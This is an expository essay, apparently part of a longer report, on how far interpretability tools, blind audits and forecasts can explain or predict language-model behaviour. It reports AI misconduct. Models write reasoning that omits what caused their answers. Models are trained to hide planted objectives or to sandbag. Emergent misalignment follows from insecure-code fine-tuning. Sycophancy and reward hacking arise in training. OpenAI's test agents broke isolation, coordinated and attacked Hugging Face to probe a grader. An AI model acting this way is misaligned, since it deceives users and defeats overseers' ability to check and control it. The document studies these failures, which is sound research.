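Haiku completes the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could do this in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital. Or training might have stored a direct association between sentences like this one and the word "Austin". Both would produce the same answer, so nobody could tell from the answer which one the model used.

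In the graph, features for Dallas contributed to features for Texas, and the word "capital" contributed to features for naming a capital. Both groups contributed to features for saying "Austin". When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Dallas features in the original model, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

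They also ran the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features represented California. When they ran the Dallas sentence again, suppressing the Texas features and activating the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence for the two steps, because a stored association between Dallas and Austin would not have produced the capital of California.

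The graph also has connections from Dallas straight to "Austin", so the model used this direct association together with the two steps. The researchers also found a feature that makes "Austin" less likely just when the model is about to output it. They suspect that features like this regulate the model's confidence, but they aren't sure. So even for a question that many American schoolchildren could answer, they found a real cause of the output but not the whole explanation.

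### How often the method works

Lindsey and colleagues write that their graphs give them "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts we've tried". They chose the prompts, judged which insights were satisfying, and say that the share is hard to quantify, so the figure doesn't show that they can explain a quarter of the model's behaviour. Even in the successful cases, they think they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, a post about the two papers, Anthropic's researchers write that "we don't understand how models do most of the things they do."

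Many of the failures come from holding attention fixed. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which it continues with "Sally". The graph traces this output to the earlier word "Sally", but does not show why the model used that word. Researchers had already found the reason in much simpler models, which is that attention picks out whatever followed "Aunt" the last time, but the new method misses this step. On a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to a feature that marks the correct option, but does not show how the model identified 1945 as correct.

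This gap would matter to a bank that used a language model to read its loan files. A loan officer might learn that a sentence on the third page lowered the applicant's score, but not why that sentence counted and the others didn't.

Error nodes also make behaviour harder to explain. When the researchers asked for a program to search for passwords, in a request with scrambled capitalisation, Haiku refused. They couldn't trace where the refusal came from because almost all the nodes for the scrambled words were error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues suspect the features did badly because the prompt was so unlike ordinary text. If so, the method is least useful for strange inputs, where people may need an explanation most.

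The labels are also sometimes wrong. The researchers found twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", but no single feature was active for all twelve, so there was no general feature for saying "during". For addition, they could check their labels by observing each feature on every sum in a fixed range, and they found numerous mistakes. For example, they had labelled one feature as responding to any sum ending in 5, when it actually responded to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. Nobody can check features about refusing requests or flattering users this completely.

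The graphs also take time to read. Lindsey and colleagues say that, when the method works, a trained person usually understands the overall picture within one or two hours. Each graph covers only one output token. At that rate, explaining every token in a 500-token answer, which is about a page, would take 500 to 1,000 hours. Not every token needs explaining, but a person who wants to know why the model reached its conclusion may not know which tokens to examine.

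### Reading the words that a model is disposed to say

A newer method gives up the step-by-step trace in return for speed. In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which introduces the Jacobian lens. At each position in the text, a model holds a long list of numbers that every layer updates, and it reads its next token off the final version. The researchers measured how a small change to the list at layer $\ell$ affects the final version, at that position and later ones, and averaged the result over a thousand prompts:

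$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final}}}{\partial h_\ell}\right]$$

$h_\ell$ is the list after layer $\ell$, and $h_{\text{final}}$ is the list after the last layer. Multiplying $h_\ell$ by $J_\ell$ and converting the result into tokens gives a ranking of the words that this state generally makes the model more likely to say, now or later. The researchers compute $J_\ell$ once for each layer, after which each reading takes very little time.

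For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the ranking includes "spider", although neither the prompt nor the answer contains that word. When the researchers replaced the spider component with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. They tried such swaps on 50 questions that required an unstated intermediate step. The answer changed to match the new concept in 54 per cent of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70 per cent with the larger Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

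The part of a model's internal state that the lens can read, which the researchers call the J-space, accounts for at most 10 per cent of the variation in the numbers that make up that state. This figure does not measure how much of the model's behaviour the lens can explain. In one experiment, the researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. The model changed its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. Both tasks depend on information about the language, but only the first depends on the J-space.

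The same division appeared when the researchers removed the most active contents of the J-space. Accuracy on questions with two reasoning steps fell almost to zero, while the model classified the sentiment of texts about as well as before. The researchers cannot yet predict whether any given task will depend on the J-space, so nobody can say what share of a model's behaviour the lens could help to explain.

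The readings are also crude. The lens finds only concepts with a one-token name, so a concept such as "prompt injection" appears in pieces. A reading that contains "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not show how the three are related, and some readings make no sense to the researchers. The researchers recommend the lens as one tool for checking models, but do not claim it would be enough. A harmful behaviour that training had made routine might bypass the J-space, as the fluent Spanish did.

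### Asking the model for its reasons

An easier method, open to ordinary users, is to ask the model why it gave an answer. Many language models also write out their reasoning before they answer. Both kinds of explanation are themselves outputs of the model, and training can make them plausible without making them accurate descriptions of what caused the answer. If they were faithful, anyone who could read would be able to check an AI system, and the specialists' trouble with graphs and lenses would matter much less.

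Ameisen and colleagues found that Haiku adds two numbers along parallel paths. Some features estimate the rough size of the sum, while others work like a lookup table for the last digit, so that numbers ending in 6 and 9 give a sum ending in 5. But when the researchers asked Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described the school method of adding the last digits and carrying the 1. The model had presumably learned this description from texts in which people explain arithmetic, and it had learned to do the sums separately.

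Lindsey and colleagues also found a case in which a model's written reasoning worked backwards from its conclusion. A user had suggested an answer to a problem, and the graph showed that this answer influenced an earlier line of the working. For example, if the last step of a problem is to multiply by 3 and the user suggests 12, a model that cannot do the earlier steps might write that they come to 4, because 4 times 3 is 12. The working would look like a calculation even though the 4 came from the user's suggestion.

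In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested how common such omissions are by giving models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint at the answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the change. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning in only 25 per cent of these cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 per cent. These rates may not hold for newer models. A hint is also easy to leave out, since a model can copy an answer without writing down any steps.

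There is more reason to take a model's written reasoning seriously when the problem is harder. When the researchers who developed the Jacobian lens removed the main contents of the J-space, Sonnet 4.5 did much worse on school mathematics problems if it had to answer at once than if it wrote out its steps. They think the written steps held intermediate results that the model would otherwise have had to keep in its J-space. If a model cannot solve a problem without writing, the writing is probably part of the cause of its answer, but it may not be the whole cause. For example, a model's remarks about an applicant's income and debts could all affect its recommendation, yet leave out the effect of her postcode.

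### Blind audits

In most of these studies, the researchers chose the cases and had no independent record of the right explanation. In a blind audit, someone trains a model to have a particular fault, which provides that record, and investigators who do not know what the fault is try to find it.

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran such an audit in 2025. Developers often train language models using reward models, programs that score answers and sometimes give high scores to bad ones. Marks and colleagues taught a model about a list of these mistakes and trained it to exploit them. One supposed mistake was giving higher scores to recipes that contained chocolate. Lindsey and colleagues report that this kind of model answered "Chocolate" when they asked it for the best ingredient to put in a soup.

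Four teams investigated the model without knowing about the hidden objective. Three had access to the weights and the training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies, and did not find it. Amodei says that some of the teams used interpretability tools productively. But the training data may have helped the successful teams at least as much as the tools did, since it contained documents about the reward models' mistakes. Only one team lacked access to the weights and data, so the effect of access is also hard to separate from that of skill or luck. Still, a bank that rents a language model from a developer usually has only the access the fourth team had.

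Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or being secretly loyal to a country, and not to confess to it. An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated the models. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeded if any was right. When it could only converse with the models, it succeeded in 35.5 per cent of investigations.

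The best tool raised this to 58 per cent without requiring a look inside the models. A second language model wrote many different text openings, and the model under investigation continued them outside the usual conversation format. Tools that read or changed the models' internal numbers did less well. Some of them helped with some models, but one that pushed the models' internal states towards honesty reduced the success rate to 22.3 per cent. Sometimes a tool produced the right evidence, but the agent failed to draw the right conclusion from it.

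Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. When they trained a model on documents that described it, the best tool led to the right answer more than 80 per cent of the time. When they trained the model on examples of the behaviour and then used the stronger of two methods to stop it from confessing, the tool hardly helped. Nobody knows which kind of planted behaviour an accidental fault would resemble. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) similarly cautions that tools which help investigators find planted behaviours may not help with natural ones.

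These success rates could understate or overstate what specialists can do. They could be too low because Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and a stronger investigator might do better. Some behaviours may also have been missed because the models rarely show them. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports a check on 13 of the smaller models that Sheshadri and colleagues had released alongside their main set. Only seven showed the stated behaviour on more than half of the prompts that should have triggered it, and clearly more often than an ordinary model did. The rates could be too high because ten guesses are generous, and a regulator who received ten different accusations against a model would not know which to believe.

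The investigator in AuditBench also knew that there was something to find, whereas a real auditor has to consider that there may be nothing. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), a blind AI auditor read answers from a model without any planted behaviour. It correctly concluded that the model had no hidden quirk only 49 per cent of the time with one set of instructions to the model, and 53 per cent with another. Human specialists can have the same trouble. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a team had to say which of five models were hiding their abilities. They got one right, and two after they could also train the models.

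Reading a model's internals works better when investigators know where to look. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) describes a search for objectives planted in two families of models, including one to promote a fictional dessert called Lunaria Mousse. The feature corresponding to the objective ranked first in all six runs, but the researchers had produced the ranking by comparing conversations that showed the objective with conversations that did not. An auditor who already had both sets of conversations would have completed much of the audit.

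Narrower systems are also easier to audit. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) reports a blinded test on 32 models that make predictions about patients. A language model tested them without access to their internal workings and found the planted flaws in 96 per cent of runs, but it also reported many problems that failed a later check. The surprising relationships it found between facts about patients held up in later patients no more often than those found by a standard statistical method. An auditor can describe a prediction model correctly without learning anything true about medicine, because the model may have learned patterns that occurred only by chance in its data.

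### Will complete explanations ever be possible?

In his 2025 essay, Amodei wrote that he would "bet strongly" that within five to ten years, interpretability would work like a brain scan for AI, very likely to detect a tendency to deceive or other serious problems. Anthropic's nearer goal was for interpretability to detect most problems reliably by 2027. In about a year, researchers had gone from being unable to identify features in large numbers to finding 30 million in one commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet, and then to tracing how features act on one another. But Amodei also thinks that even a small model may contain a billion concepts, of which 30 million would be 3 per cent.

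He worries that AI will improve faster than the tools for understanding it. He thought that systems as capable as a "country of geniuses" might arrive as early as 2026 or 2027, before the scan was ready. So he wants companies to spend more on interpretability, and governments to give that research more time by keeping advanced chips from China. The audits of 2026 suggest that the 2027 goal was too ambitious, since even the best tool in AuditBench missed the planted behaviour in 42 per cent of investigations.

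Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott replied to Amodei in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They argue that a large model is a complex system, like the weather, and that meteorologists don't make forecasts by following individual molecules. A model's weights can fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind is perhaps a paragraph long. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, they say, developers would hardly have needed such a large model. A summary has to omit something, and it will tend to omit the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

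This is a strong argument against a short explanation of everything a model does, but a much weaker one against explanations of single outputs. The model's route from Dallas to Austin can be explained in one sentence because that sentence does not need to cover other prompts. An explanation can also be long. No biologist can hold all of biology in mind, but biologists share the work and look things up. Hendrycks and Hiscott could correctly reply that explaining outputs one by one does not reveal what the model will do in a case nobody has examined. Such explanations are therefore not enough for safety, but they could still help a loan officer dealing with a particular refusal.

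Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue from the field's record, concluding that the returns have been "roughly nonexistent". In 2020 researchers replaced layers of a network with random numbers and found that the pictures from one kind of saliency map barely changed, so the pictures could hardly show what the network had learned. In 2023 a team at DeepMind spent months tracing how the language model Chinchilla did one task, but their account fitted less well when they slightly changed the format of the questions. In March 2025 Google DeepMind gave lower priority to sparse autoencoders, an earlier way of finding features, after they did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent.

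That complaint is too harsh if it means that researchers have learned nothing, because the California swap tested a specific claim about the original model and the claim held up. It is fairer about practical benefits, since sparse autoencoders gave the investigator little help in AuditBench. The team at Anthropic can answer the complaint about months of work, because a successful graph now takes them hours. They also describe their method as a stepping stone and expect to replace it with something quite different, though a critic will reply that people in the field have said this before.

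Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer a top-down approach called representation engineering. Researchers look for a pattern across many neurons that goes with a general trait such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken the pattern to change how the model behaves. They do not need to know what the separate parts do. But the tool that pushed models towards honesty in AuditBench worked in much this way, and investigators did worse with it than without it. AuditBench tested whether investigators could find hidden behaviour, however, and the approach might still be useful for controlling behaviour that researchers already know about.

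Some researchers who study models' internal mechanisms have lowered their aims too. At the end of 2025, Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind said they had turned from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to using whatever partial understanding helps with a particular safety problem. Lindsey and colleagues also warn that finding nothing wrong with a model using their method would be only very modest evidence that the model was safe.

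A rough calculation shows how modest the evidence from an audit can be. Suppose that one model in ten has a hidden fault, and that an audit finds the fault in 58 per cent of faulty models, the best rate in AuditBench. Suppose also that the audit clears only half of the sound models, as the blind auditor did with the ordinary one. These rates come from different experiments, so the result is only an illustration. Out of 1,000 models, 100 are faulty and the audit clears 42 of them. It also clears 450 of the 900 sound models. A model that passes therefore still has a probability of

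$$\frac{42}{42 + 450} \approx 8.5\%$$

of being faulty, compared with 10 per cent before anyone examined it.

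## How well can specialists predict what a model will do?

A bank that cannot get a full explanation or a convincing audit of a model might settle for a prediction of what it will do. If the developers could predict how the model would treat any application, the loan officer could rely on it much as doctors relied on aspirin before they knew how it worked. Specialists can make some good predictions about models, but most are about averages, and the officer has to deal with individual applicants.

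### Averages and particular cases

In 2023 OpenAI reported that it had predicted the average error of its language model GPT-4 before training had finished. The company trained much smaller models, none of which used more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation, and fitted a curve to their errors:

$$L(C) = aC^b + c$$

$C$ is the amount of computation, $L(C)$ is the average error in predicting the next token, and $a$, $b$ and $c$ are the numbers that make the curve fit. The curve came very close to GPT-4's actual error. But OpenAI said some abilities remained hard to predict. On one test, larger models had done worse than smaller ones, but GPT-4 did much better.

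People outside the companies can predict averages too. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, helped to score a survey in which 421 people forecast the best results that AI systems would achieve by the end of 2025. These were the median forecasts for five benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems:

| Benchmark | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
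| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

Results from a new OpenAI model, o3, soon raised the starting scores for software repairs to 71.7 per cent and for mathematics to 24 per cent, which made those two forecasts easier. Even so, the forecasters did well on every benchmark except Cybench. They did worse on questions about the wider world. They expected three leading AI companies to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They also gave only a 30 per cent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the chemical, biological and nuclear risk from its models to "high", which it did.

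Averages are easier to predict partly because errors in opposite directions cancel out. If a model has a probability $p$ of solving each of $n$ similar problems, chance typically moves its score by about

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

If a model solves 80 per cent of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, the standard error of that score is less than 2 percentage points. But someone who predicts that the model will solve the next problem will still be wrong about one time in five.

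Even the average score is unreliable when a test has few problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a survey from late 2025 about LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert forecast that the best score would be 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent soon after the survey closed.

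The Forecasting Research Institute concludes that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress, and it had found the same tendency on three older benchmarks. But it cautions that the problems on LiveCodeBench Pro change, so later scores on new problems could be lower. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems. When the experts made their forecasts, each of the top four models had solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 solved five, or 33 per cent. The experts were too pessimistic, but perhaps by less than the gap between the two percentages, because with 15 problems chance alone typically moves a score of 33 per cent by about 12 points.

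Specialists can predict a model's average accuracy perfectly without knowing which decisions it will get wrong. Suppose a bank's model judges 900 of 1,000 applications correctly, and its developers correctly predict that an update will raise this to 920. The update might correct 20 mistakes and change nothing else. Or it might correct all 100 old mistakes and make 80 new ones, changing the decision for 180 applicants. The developers' prediction would be equally accurate in either case, but a bank officer could not use it to identify which applicants to worry about.

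A rare fault can also appear while average performance improves. An update that makes a model insult one user in 10,000 lowers the share of good answers by only 0.01 percentage points. Benchmarks miss behaviour that nobody thought to measure, and most of the surprises described below came from such behaviour.

### Training on bad code

Developers often fine-tune a finished model, meaning they train it a little more on examples of a particular task. In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for programming help, each paired with an answer whose code had a security weakness that the answer did not mention. The resulting model wrote insecure code, as one would expect, but it also gave malicious answers in conversations unrelated to code, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The researchers named this emergent misalignment.

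The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave such answers about 20 per cent of the time to eight questions the researchers had selected, while the original GPT-4o never did. According to the summary in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It did not appear when the training examples contained secure code or presented the insecure code as educational. The same insecure code had different effects depending on the request that came before it, so even a specialist who had read every example might have missed the importance of the request.

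Betley's group discovered the effect by accident, so there was no forecast to compare it with. Before publishing, they showed other researchers a long list of possible results, with the real ones mixed in, and asked how surprising each would be. Owain Evans, one of the group, reported that the researchers found the real results highly surprising. Their ratings are better evidence than a claim of surprise made afterwards, because people who know a result tend to think they would have expected it. But the ratings don't show what probability the researchers would have given each result.

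Later experiments found the effect with many other kinds of training data, at very different rates. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), three models fine-tuned on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice gave misaligned answers to unrelated prompts 26.8, 34.5 and 27.3 per cent of the time, respectively. *Position* (2026) reports the effect with harmless data too. Fine-tuning on unusual aesthetic preferences led to misaligned answers in 5.9 per cent of coherent responses, and fine-tuning on a taste for toilet humour and the like in 4.5 per cent. Another group had reported 4 per cent for misaligned code. The experiments used different models and questions, so the rates do not show which data are worst. But a developer cannot rule out the problem by checking that the training examples are harmless.

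### Two explanations of the effect

OpenAI researchers soon proposed a mechanism. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) first reproduced the effect by training models to give wrong advice on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. A model trained to give bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when a user wrote that they needed money quickly.

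Wang and colleagues then used a sparse autoencoder to split GPT-4o's internal state into 2.1 million features. They ran the same prompts through the model before and after fine-tuning, and picked 1,000 features whose activity had risen. To find out which of these affected the answers, they strengthened each one in the original model and kept the ten that produced the most misalignment. One was active in text by or about toxic characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o malicious, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better.

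Their explanation is that GPT-4o had already learned to write in the voices of many kinds of character, including villains, from the text it was first trained on. Fine-tuning on bad answers then made the model more likely to write like a villain in general, because that was one way to make bad answers more likely. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. They searched a million web documents for text related to these features and kept finding stories about villains and domination.

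Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea that the model takes on an evil persona. They argue that the effect depends on how similar a new prompt is to the training data, as the original model represents them. They measured the distance between a prompt and the average training prompt as

$$d = 1 - \cos(h, \bar{h}),$$

where $h$ is the list of numbers inside the model for the new prompt, $\bar{h}$ is the average of these lists for the training prompts, and the cosine is 1 when the two point in the same direction. The greater the distance, the less malicious the answers were after fine-tuning. Across twelve combinations of model and training data, the average rank correlation was −0.73, where −1 would mean that sorting prompts by distance puts them in exactly the reverse order of maliciousness.

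Li and colleagues also rewrote the training examples in a different format, for instance turning medical advice into code, while keeping the content. On average this cut the rate of misalignment by about half. Fine-tuned models gave less malicious answers as prompts became less similar to the training data, but models that were simply told to act evil did not. This counts against the claim that fine-tuning switches the whole model to an evil character. It is compatible with the weaker claim that features for such characters help cause the malicious answers and become more active on prompts that resemble the training data.

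If Li and colleagues are right, a developer could work out before fine-tuning which prompts to worry about most. This would be progress, but the method mainly predicts averages, since they calculated the correlations after grouping prompts into bins of up to 20. They also chose the layer of each model that gave the best correlation, although many other layers gave similar results. Their method ranks prompts by how strongly harmful fine-tuning will affect them, but a developer with a new set of training examples would first want to know whether training on them will do any harm.

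Wang and colleagues partly answer that. The toxic feature they identified sometimes became more active before the model's sampled answers showed any misalignment, so it could serve as an early warning. They also found that about 200 examples of good code were enough to undo the effect of the insecure code. Specialists now understand this surprise much better than when it was discovered, but they could only study it after it had happened.

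### The update that flattered users

Emergent misalignment came from deliberately bad training data, but OpenAI unintentionally made GPT-4o much more sycophantic with a ChatGPT update that reached all users by 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered people, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update generally did well on the company's standard tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but its checks before release didn't include a test for it. The company released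 the update despite the testers' concerns, and later said this was "the wrong call".

So the specialists had some warning, even though the update surprised OpenAI. But an expert can't predict what will go wrong, or how badly, just from a feeling that something is off, and presumably some models that felt slightly off turned out to be fine.

OpenAI first said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, an explanation that Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, called "relatively thin". A few days later the company named a more specific cause. In training, OpenAI combines scores for several things, such as accuracy, safety and whether users like an answer. The update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial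 when the company tested it separately.

For example, suppose an honest answer gets 8 points from the main score and 5 from users' ratings, while a flattering answer gets 6 and 9. Two separate changes each move a quarter of the total weight from the main score to users' ratings.

| Weight of the main score | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8 | 6 |
| 75%, after either change alone | 7.25 | 6.75 |
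| 50%, after both changes | 6.5 | 7.5 |

Training still favours the honest answer if either change is made alone, but it favours flattery if both are made. Someone who tested the changes one at a time would conclude that both were safe.

OpenAI described its account as an early assessment and did not publish an experiment in which it removed the new score and retrained the model, so the cause is likely but not proven. The model's behavior went against what OpenAI had intended. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher there, told Fortune (2025) that the company's written specification has an entire section against sycophancy.

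### Tracing the goblins

A year later, OpenAI had more success finding the cause of an odd habit. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that after the company released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the word "goblin" appeared 175 per cent more often in ChatGPT's answers. The model was using goblins and gremlins in its metaphors. A safety researcher had noticed a few and asked colleagues to count them, but the numbers did not seem alarming.

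With GPT-5.4 the habit grew worse, and this time OpenAI found a pattern. Users could choose a personality for ChatGPT, and one of the choices was "Nerdy". It accounted for only 2.5 per cent of responses but 66.7 per cent of all mentions of goblins. This means that goblins were about 78 times as common in Nerdy responses as in others:

$$\frac{66.7 / 2.5}{33.3 / 97.5} \approx 78$$

The company then compared training answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins with answers to the same tasks that did not. The score meant to encourage the Nerdy style favoured the answers with creatures in 76.2 per cent of the datasets. Nobody had decided to reward mentions of goblins, but the model had learned to include them because they raised its score.

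This did not explain why goblins also appeared for users who had never chosen Nerdy. OpenAI found that as goblins became more common during training in answers given with the Nerdy instructions, they also became more common in answers given without them, by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI thinks the habit then reinforced itself, because developers use some of a model's answers as training examples for later models. It searched the training examples for GPT-5.5 and found many that contained goblins and gremlins. Further investigation also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

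This is a good explanation, and finding it did not require anyone to interpret the weights. It did require training scores, old answers and usage figures that only the developer had. OpenAI found the cause only after GPT-5.5 was already in training, so that model had the habit too, and the company had to add an instruction to its programming tool to suppress it. Mentioning goblins does little harm, but a habit of marking down applicants from one part of town could spread in the same way and would be much harder to notice.

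### Why did the agents attack Hugging Face?

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the security skills of tens of thousands of AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks using software tools. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

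METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the best outside account of why. Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. They examined about 1,300 records of what agents did, including the reasoning the agents wrote as they worked.

Most of the agents seem to have joined the attack to learn more about a program they believed would score their work. METR found that the more natural guess, that they wanted to steal the answers to their tasks, was mostly wrong. The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers, but they had read a paper about the test and concluded that the scoring program would check their records and reject any answer they had got by cheating. OpenAI had not set up any such check, so the agents could have got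 full marks by handing in the answers they had. Many of the tasks were also impossible to solve in the intended way, which gave the agents a reason to look for other ways.

To study motives, the investigators had an AI system label the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Each agent could receive several labels. The system labelled 97 agents as interested in the scoring program, 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' records, and 21 as wanting to help other agents. In their reasoning, agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. At least one refused to take part for that reason, but such doubts rarely stopped the others.

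METR is cautious about what this proves. The investigators did not have time to check the labels closely, and the records were so long that they had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol. That model was one of the two involved in the attack, and it often adopted the point of view of the agents in the records. Agents had disguised actions in about 7 per cent of the records, though the investigators found only small and obvious examples. Written reasoning can also leave out what caused a decision, as the experiments with hints showed.

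Even if the labels are all correct, they explain only the agents' immediate aim, not why training produced models that would go to such lengths for a test score, or help strangers to do so. METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded that question. One OpenAI researcher mentioned that agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which might be part of the answer, but the investigators could not pursue it. OpenAI had also deactivated the main model involved, so the investigators could not test whether it behaved better on a different task.

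The agreement also did not cover whether the behaviour belonged to a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. There had been earlier signs, as OpenAI has said that agents were using unauthorised message boards in training from May. But knowing that agents sometimes leave each other messages is far from enough to predict that hundreds of them will attack another company. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to ask whether such misbehaviour comes from particular training runs, and whether the developer's remedies would deal with the cause. METR expects a full inquiry to take weeks or months.

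### Are the surprises typical?

A defender of the specialists could object that all these cases were chosen because they were surprising. Companies rarely publish articles saying that an update behaved as expected, so one wrong prediction about a model could make the news while thousands of correct ones go unreported. By May 2025 OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and its account of the sycophantic one mentions no other that it had to withdraw.

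The cases show that specialists can miss important behaviour even with full access to a model, which is enough to refute the claim that builders always know what their systems will do. But the objection is right that the cases do not show how often this happens. Nor does a surprise prove that a forecast was bad, because someone who gives each of 20 strange behaviours a 5 per cent chance should expect one of them to occur on average.

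Measuring how well specialists predict requires predictions made in advance, with both failures and successes counted. The survey that Epoch AI scored meets this standard, so it is better evidence than any collection of anecdotes. But its questions were mostly about benchmarks and other totals. Respondents came mainly through social media and a newsletter, and although 73 per cent claimed some professional or academic experience in AI, most of those had five years or less.

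To build a similar record for particular behaviours, specialists would receive the training data before an update or a fine-tuning experiment, along with a list of possible behaviours, such as flattering users, refusing harmless requests or treating applicants differently by postcode. They would give each a probability, and an outsider would keep the forecasts until the tests were complete. People without technical training should make forecasts too, so that the results can be compared to see whether expertise helped. Forecasters are unlikely to think of some behaviours, such as mentioning goblins, so the list should also include the possibility that the developer will have to withdraw the update because of something not on the list.

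A common way to score such forecasts is the Brier score, the average of

$$(p - o)^2,$$

where $p$ is the probability and $o$ is 1 if the behaviour occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If one of the 20 behaviours occurs, the forecaster who gave each of them 5 per cent scores 0.0475. Someone who confidently said that none would occur scores 0.05, which is hardly worse. It would therefore take a large number of forecasts to separate specialists who understand rare failures from those who ignore them. Five major updates a year would not supply enough, but researchers can fine-tune small models by the dozen, as they did for AuditBench, and could ask for predictions each time.

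## Do people who know more about AI trust it more accurately?

Specialists often cannot predict which of a model's outputs will be wrong, but they might still be better than other people at deciding when to rely on it. A loan officer who has taken a short course might be better at this too. The objections to the competence proposal did not rule out the more modest claim that some teaching may help people decide when to rely on AI without enabling them to explain what it does.

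### Accepting right and wrong advice

The opposite of over-reliance is under-reliance, which means rejecting a system's output when it is right. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes over-reliance, which is a behavior, from trust, which is an attitude. An officer who distrusts the scoring system may still follow it because she has forty files to finish by evening.

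Suppose that the system advises her to approve or refuse each of 100 applications, and that it is right about 80 of them.

| | She accepts the advice | She rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| The advice is right | 72 | 8 (under-reliance) |
| The advice is wrong | 12 (over-reliance) | 8 |

She accepts 12 of the 20 pieces of wrong advice, an over-reliance rate of 60 per cent, and rejects 8 of the 80 pieces of right advice, an under-reliance rate of 10 per cent. She decides 80 applications correctly, 72 by accepting right advice and 8 by rejecting wrong advice. She would also have decided 80 correctly if she had accepted all the advice.

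If she takes a course on AI, she might trust the system more, trust it less, or get better at judging when to trust it.

| | Right advice accepted (of 80) | Wrong advice accepted (of 20) | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the course | 72 | 12 | 80 |
| More trust | 80 | 20 | 80 |
| Less trust | 60 | 8 | 72 |
| Better-placed trust | 76 | 4 | 92 |

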